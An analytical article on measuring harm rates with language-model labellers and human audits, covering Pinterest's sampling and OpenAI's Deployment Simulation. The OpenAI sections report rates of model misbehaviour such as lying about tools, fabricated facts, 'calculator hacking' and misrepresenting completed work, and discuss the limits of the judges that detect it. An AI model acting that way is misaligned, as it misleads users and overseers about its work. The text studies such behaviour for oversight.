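Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the language model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. It also tests the model on a gold set, which policy specialists have labelled. It launches the metric only if the differences are within limits set for the relevant policy. After launch, people review a random subset of each day's sample, and the company retests the model on updated gold sets.

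The daily checks matter most for the estimate because they come from the same weighted sample as the measurement. They can show whether the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed items, which a gold set may not show.

On gold sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5%. Individual models varied much more. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below a single trained reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. A majority vote of three model labels had a recall 5 points below the reviewer's and a false positive rate 2.7 points below.

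Since a false positive rate can't be negative, the human reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7% on that gold set. If the same rate applied to live traffic and 0.3% of views went to violating content, a human reviewer would produce about nine false positives for every real violation. Ordinary content is probably easier to judge than the gold set, so the rate on live traffic should be lower. The size of that difference is crucial when violations are rare, but Pinterest keeps the error rates for its policies confidential.

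The company normally reports the rate without correcting for labelling errors. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured harm rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect.

Just below the first limit, roughly a tenth of the reported violations would be false. That may be acceptable for following a trend if the errors stay constant, but it is a sizeable error in the estimated harm rate itself. Showing that the false positive rate is below the limit also takes many human labels. With a measured harm rate of 0.3%, the limit is 0.03%, and people would have to check about 10,000 harmless items and find no false positives to be 95% confident that the rate is below it. Dobi and colleagues say this is why they set their validation budgets with harmless items in mind.

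The second condition is needed to measure the trend accurately. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can usually detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week's average and another's. A small change in the labeller's false positive rate could look like a real change of that size. Dobi and colleagues find that in many policy areas, inconsistent labels and shifts in topic cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does, so adding labels would not make the metric much more reliable.

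False positives tend to push the measured rate of a rare violation upwards, so Pinterest checks sudden rises by labelling the same items again and sending the violations that most influence the estimate to specialists. If the specialists confirm a problem, Pinterest re-estimates both recall and the false positive rate and recalculates the affected days. Removing only the false positives found on those days would bias the series downwards, because it would leave the errors on other days in place and would not account for missed violations.

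The measured harm rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling reveals violations that reports don't, since people often don't report harms and may have looked for the content themselves. That is plausible, but they give no figure for the correlation, and errors in either series would also weaken it.

Pinterest's system meets the main sampling requirement, because every item that anyone viewed can be selected. Humans audit the labels but do not supply them. The company calculates a 95% interval for each daily rate, but the interval accounts for labelling errors only when the correction is active. Pinterest publishes only relative results, so outsiders cannot see the harm rates or their intervals.

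### One set of labels for many experiments

Pinterest also needs rates for its experiments, in which different groups of users see different versions of the service. About 250 groups are active each day, far too many to label a separate sample for each. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reuses the daily labels. Pinterest divides risk scores into buckets and estimates the violating share of each bucket from the labelled sample of all traffic. To estimate a group's rate, it multiplies each share by the fraction of the group's views in that bucket and adds the results.

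This is poststratification by score, except that the violation rates within the buckets come from all users rather than from the group itself. It works if a change to the service moves views between buckets without changing how often items in a bucket violate the policy.

In one experiment where that assumption may not hold, Pinterest removed items that scored above a threshold, then estimated the effect both with the buckets and with separate samples that a language model labelled.

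| | Separate samples | Buckets |
|---|---|---|
| First category, without the filter | 3.61% | 3.81% |
| First category, with the filter | 2.91% | 2.78% |
| Reduction (points) | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Second category, without the filter | 1.32% | 1.36% |
| Second category, with the filter | 1.01% | 0.87% |
| Reduction (points) | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The bucket method made both filters look about 1.5 times as effective as the separate samples did. Xu and colleagues say that the effects agree in sign and magnitude, and that all the bucket estimates fall within the 95% intervals from the separate samples. However, one estimate, 0.87%, is just below its group's interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Sampling error may explain part of the gap between the methods. Another possible explanation is that similar items with lower scores replaced the filtered ones, so the remaining buckets contained more violations than usual.

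Across about 300 checks, the bucket method's 95% interval contained the estimate from a separate sample 92% of the time. Even a perfect method would have fallen short of 95%, because the separate estimates also have sampling errors. Both methods use labels from the same language model, so these checks can't detect errors that the model makes in both.

An AI provider might want to compare two chatbots by applying the same bucket rates to each. It should label some outputs from each to check that conversations with the same score are equally likely to be harmful for both chatbots.

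### OpenAI's production rates

In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting, before a new model's release, how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages from ChatGPT logs, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking labelled each reply in 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking also labelled a sample of the model's real replies. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started to use the method in its safety review.

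Williams and colleagues sampled eligible user messages uniformly, regardless of whether a classifier had flagged the conversation. They used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies. The standard errors are based on the sample of about 700,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, measured | Standard error |
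|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 6.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 5.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 4.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information.

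OpenAI did not use human audits for these rates. It has so many automated labels that a uniform sample is precise enough for most of the categories. It publishes error bars of one standard error, but they cover only sampling error.

The judge's errors could easily be larger. The measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm is about one reply in 27,000, and false positives alone would produce that rate if the judge mislabeled one harmless reply in 27,000 as unsafe help with self-harm. No ordinary test set is large enough to rule this out.

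Williams and colleagues say they reused judges that OpenAI had previously validated for its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. They don't report how often the judges agreed with people in these categories, or the false positive rates. They acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect, and that the judges' ability to detect deception often depends on evidence of intent in the models' written reasoning.

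### Why good predictions do not validate the judge

The predictions were often informative. For example, the simulation predicted a threefold increase in lying about tools, which did occur. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. OpenAI's existing tests on deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13.

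For GPT-5.4, however, the method was not clearly better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, where the measured rate was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

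These results don't test the judge's accuracy, because the same judge labels both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it missed half of all unsafe replies, both the predicted rate and the measured rate would be halved, and the prediction would look just as good. OpenAI would need labels from people to check whether the production rate is right.

The measured rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may account for some of it. The harm rate is therefore likely to change from month to month, so treating old audits as part of a new sample could bias the estimate.

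### Harms that nobody has defined yet

A judge can only count harms that someone has described to it, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that, with about 700,000 replies, they could rule out any new kind with a rate above 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. The search found no new kinds for GPT-5.4.

A misbehaviour at exactly that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, and the chance that it appears fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. Williams and colleagues assume there are at most 10 new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one of them this way is at most 5%.

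They also assume that the search always notices a new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. If the search recognized only one instance in ten and still needed 10 recognized instances to identify a pattern, the threshold would be about ten times as high. The main evidence for the search's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was relatively common.

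A uniform sample of this size is too small to measure the rates of rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note, for example, that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling to estimate these rates.

### Predictions from public conversations

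Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could substitute for them. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by users in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final reply. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies in 19 categories. They then compared the results with production rates based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

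The public data gave a rough idea of which failures were common and which were rare. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. If the prediction was 30 per 100,000, the true rate could therefore easily be 10 or 90, and occasionally near 3 or 300.

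Some of this error comes from chance. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies should contain about four cases, and about one such sample in 40 would contain none. But most of the categories are common enough that chance can't explain a threefold error. The errors in those categories come mainly from differences between WildChat and current use, so a larger sample of WildChat would not reduce them.

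These errors are large compared with those of a provider with its own logs. Even the count of confirmed flags in the running example is off by a factor of only 1.5. Public conversations are more useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models in each category by WildChat rate and by production rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. These categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Their raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat is a poor source of such failures because its conversations are mostly short and involve few tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

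The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error that the same post reports across all eight categories of misalignment, because six of the eight are agentic. The two figures must average the errors in different ways, and a few predictions close to zero may account for most of the larger one. The larger figure supports the conclusion that the agentic predictions are unreliable, but not that a typical one is wrong by a factor of 37.

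Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for replies that concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested whether the choice of judge mattered by replacing the original judge with OpenAI's o3 in a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies. Only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on one judge. The test provides little evidence about the absolute rates, because both judges come from the same company and may miss the same harms or favour the same kinds of reply.

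### Using classifiers to choose what to read

OpenAI has also worked on finding failures more efficiently. Its alignment blog lists a method called LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), which OpenAI describes as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for evaluation. A logistic classifier is a simple model that estimates a probability, here from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

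Such a method could serve the same purpose as Pinterest's risk scores, but only if every conversation has a known, positive chance of selection. OpenAI does not mention selection probabilities in its short description.

Users' reactions are another signal. OpenAI used language models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then to look for a cause in ChatGPT's behaviour. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

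That makes it a useful place to look for unfamiliar problems, but it would hardly improve an estimate of the harm rate. Suppose 10% of conversations show a worsening mood and are twice as likely as the rest to be harmful. Dividing the audits optimally between the two groups would reduce the number needed by only about 1.4%, whereas the flags in the running example reduce it by about half.

### What human audits could add

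Neither company uses a dual-frame estimator for these measurements, and apparently no published measurement of AI outputs does either. This is unsurprising because a company that can score its own log before sampling has no overlap to correct. OpenAI's more important omission is that it publishes no human labels with its production rates.

OpenAI could add human audits to its existing labels. The judge's labels divide the 700,000 replies into those with a suspected harm and those without, and people could audit replies from both groups. Suppose that 80% of the roughly 770 replies labelled as sexual content really are violations, and that the judge misses a fifth of all violations. With 10,000 audits, people could read all 770 and a random 9,230 of the others. They would expect to find about two missed violations, each representing about 76 in the full set. On average, the estimate would equal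 the true rate of 110 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 16. Auditing a simple random sample of 10,000 replies would give a standard error of 33.

For unsafe help with self-harm, people could easily read all 26 or so suspected cases and remove the false positives. Finding the cases the judge missed would be much harder. If nearly 10,000 audits of other replies found no further cases, there could still be as many as 210 among the 700,000, or 30 per 100,000, about eight times the published rate. To narrow this range, OpenAI would have to concentrate the audits on replies that a second classifier flagged as suspicious, while giving all the others a known chance of selection, as Pinterest does.
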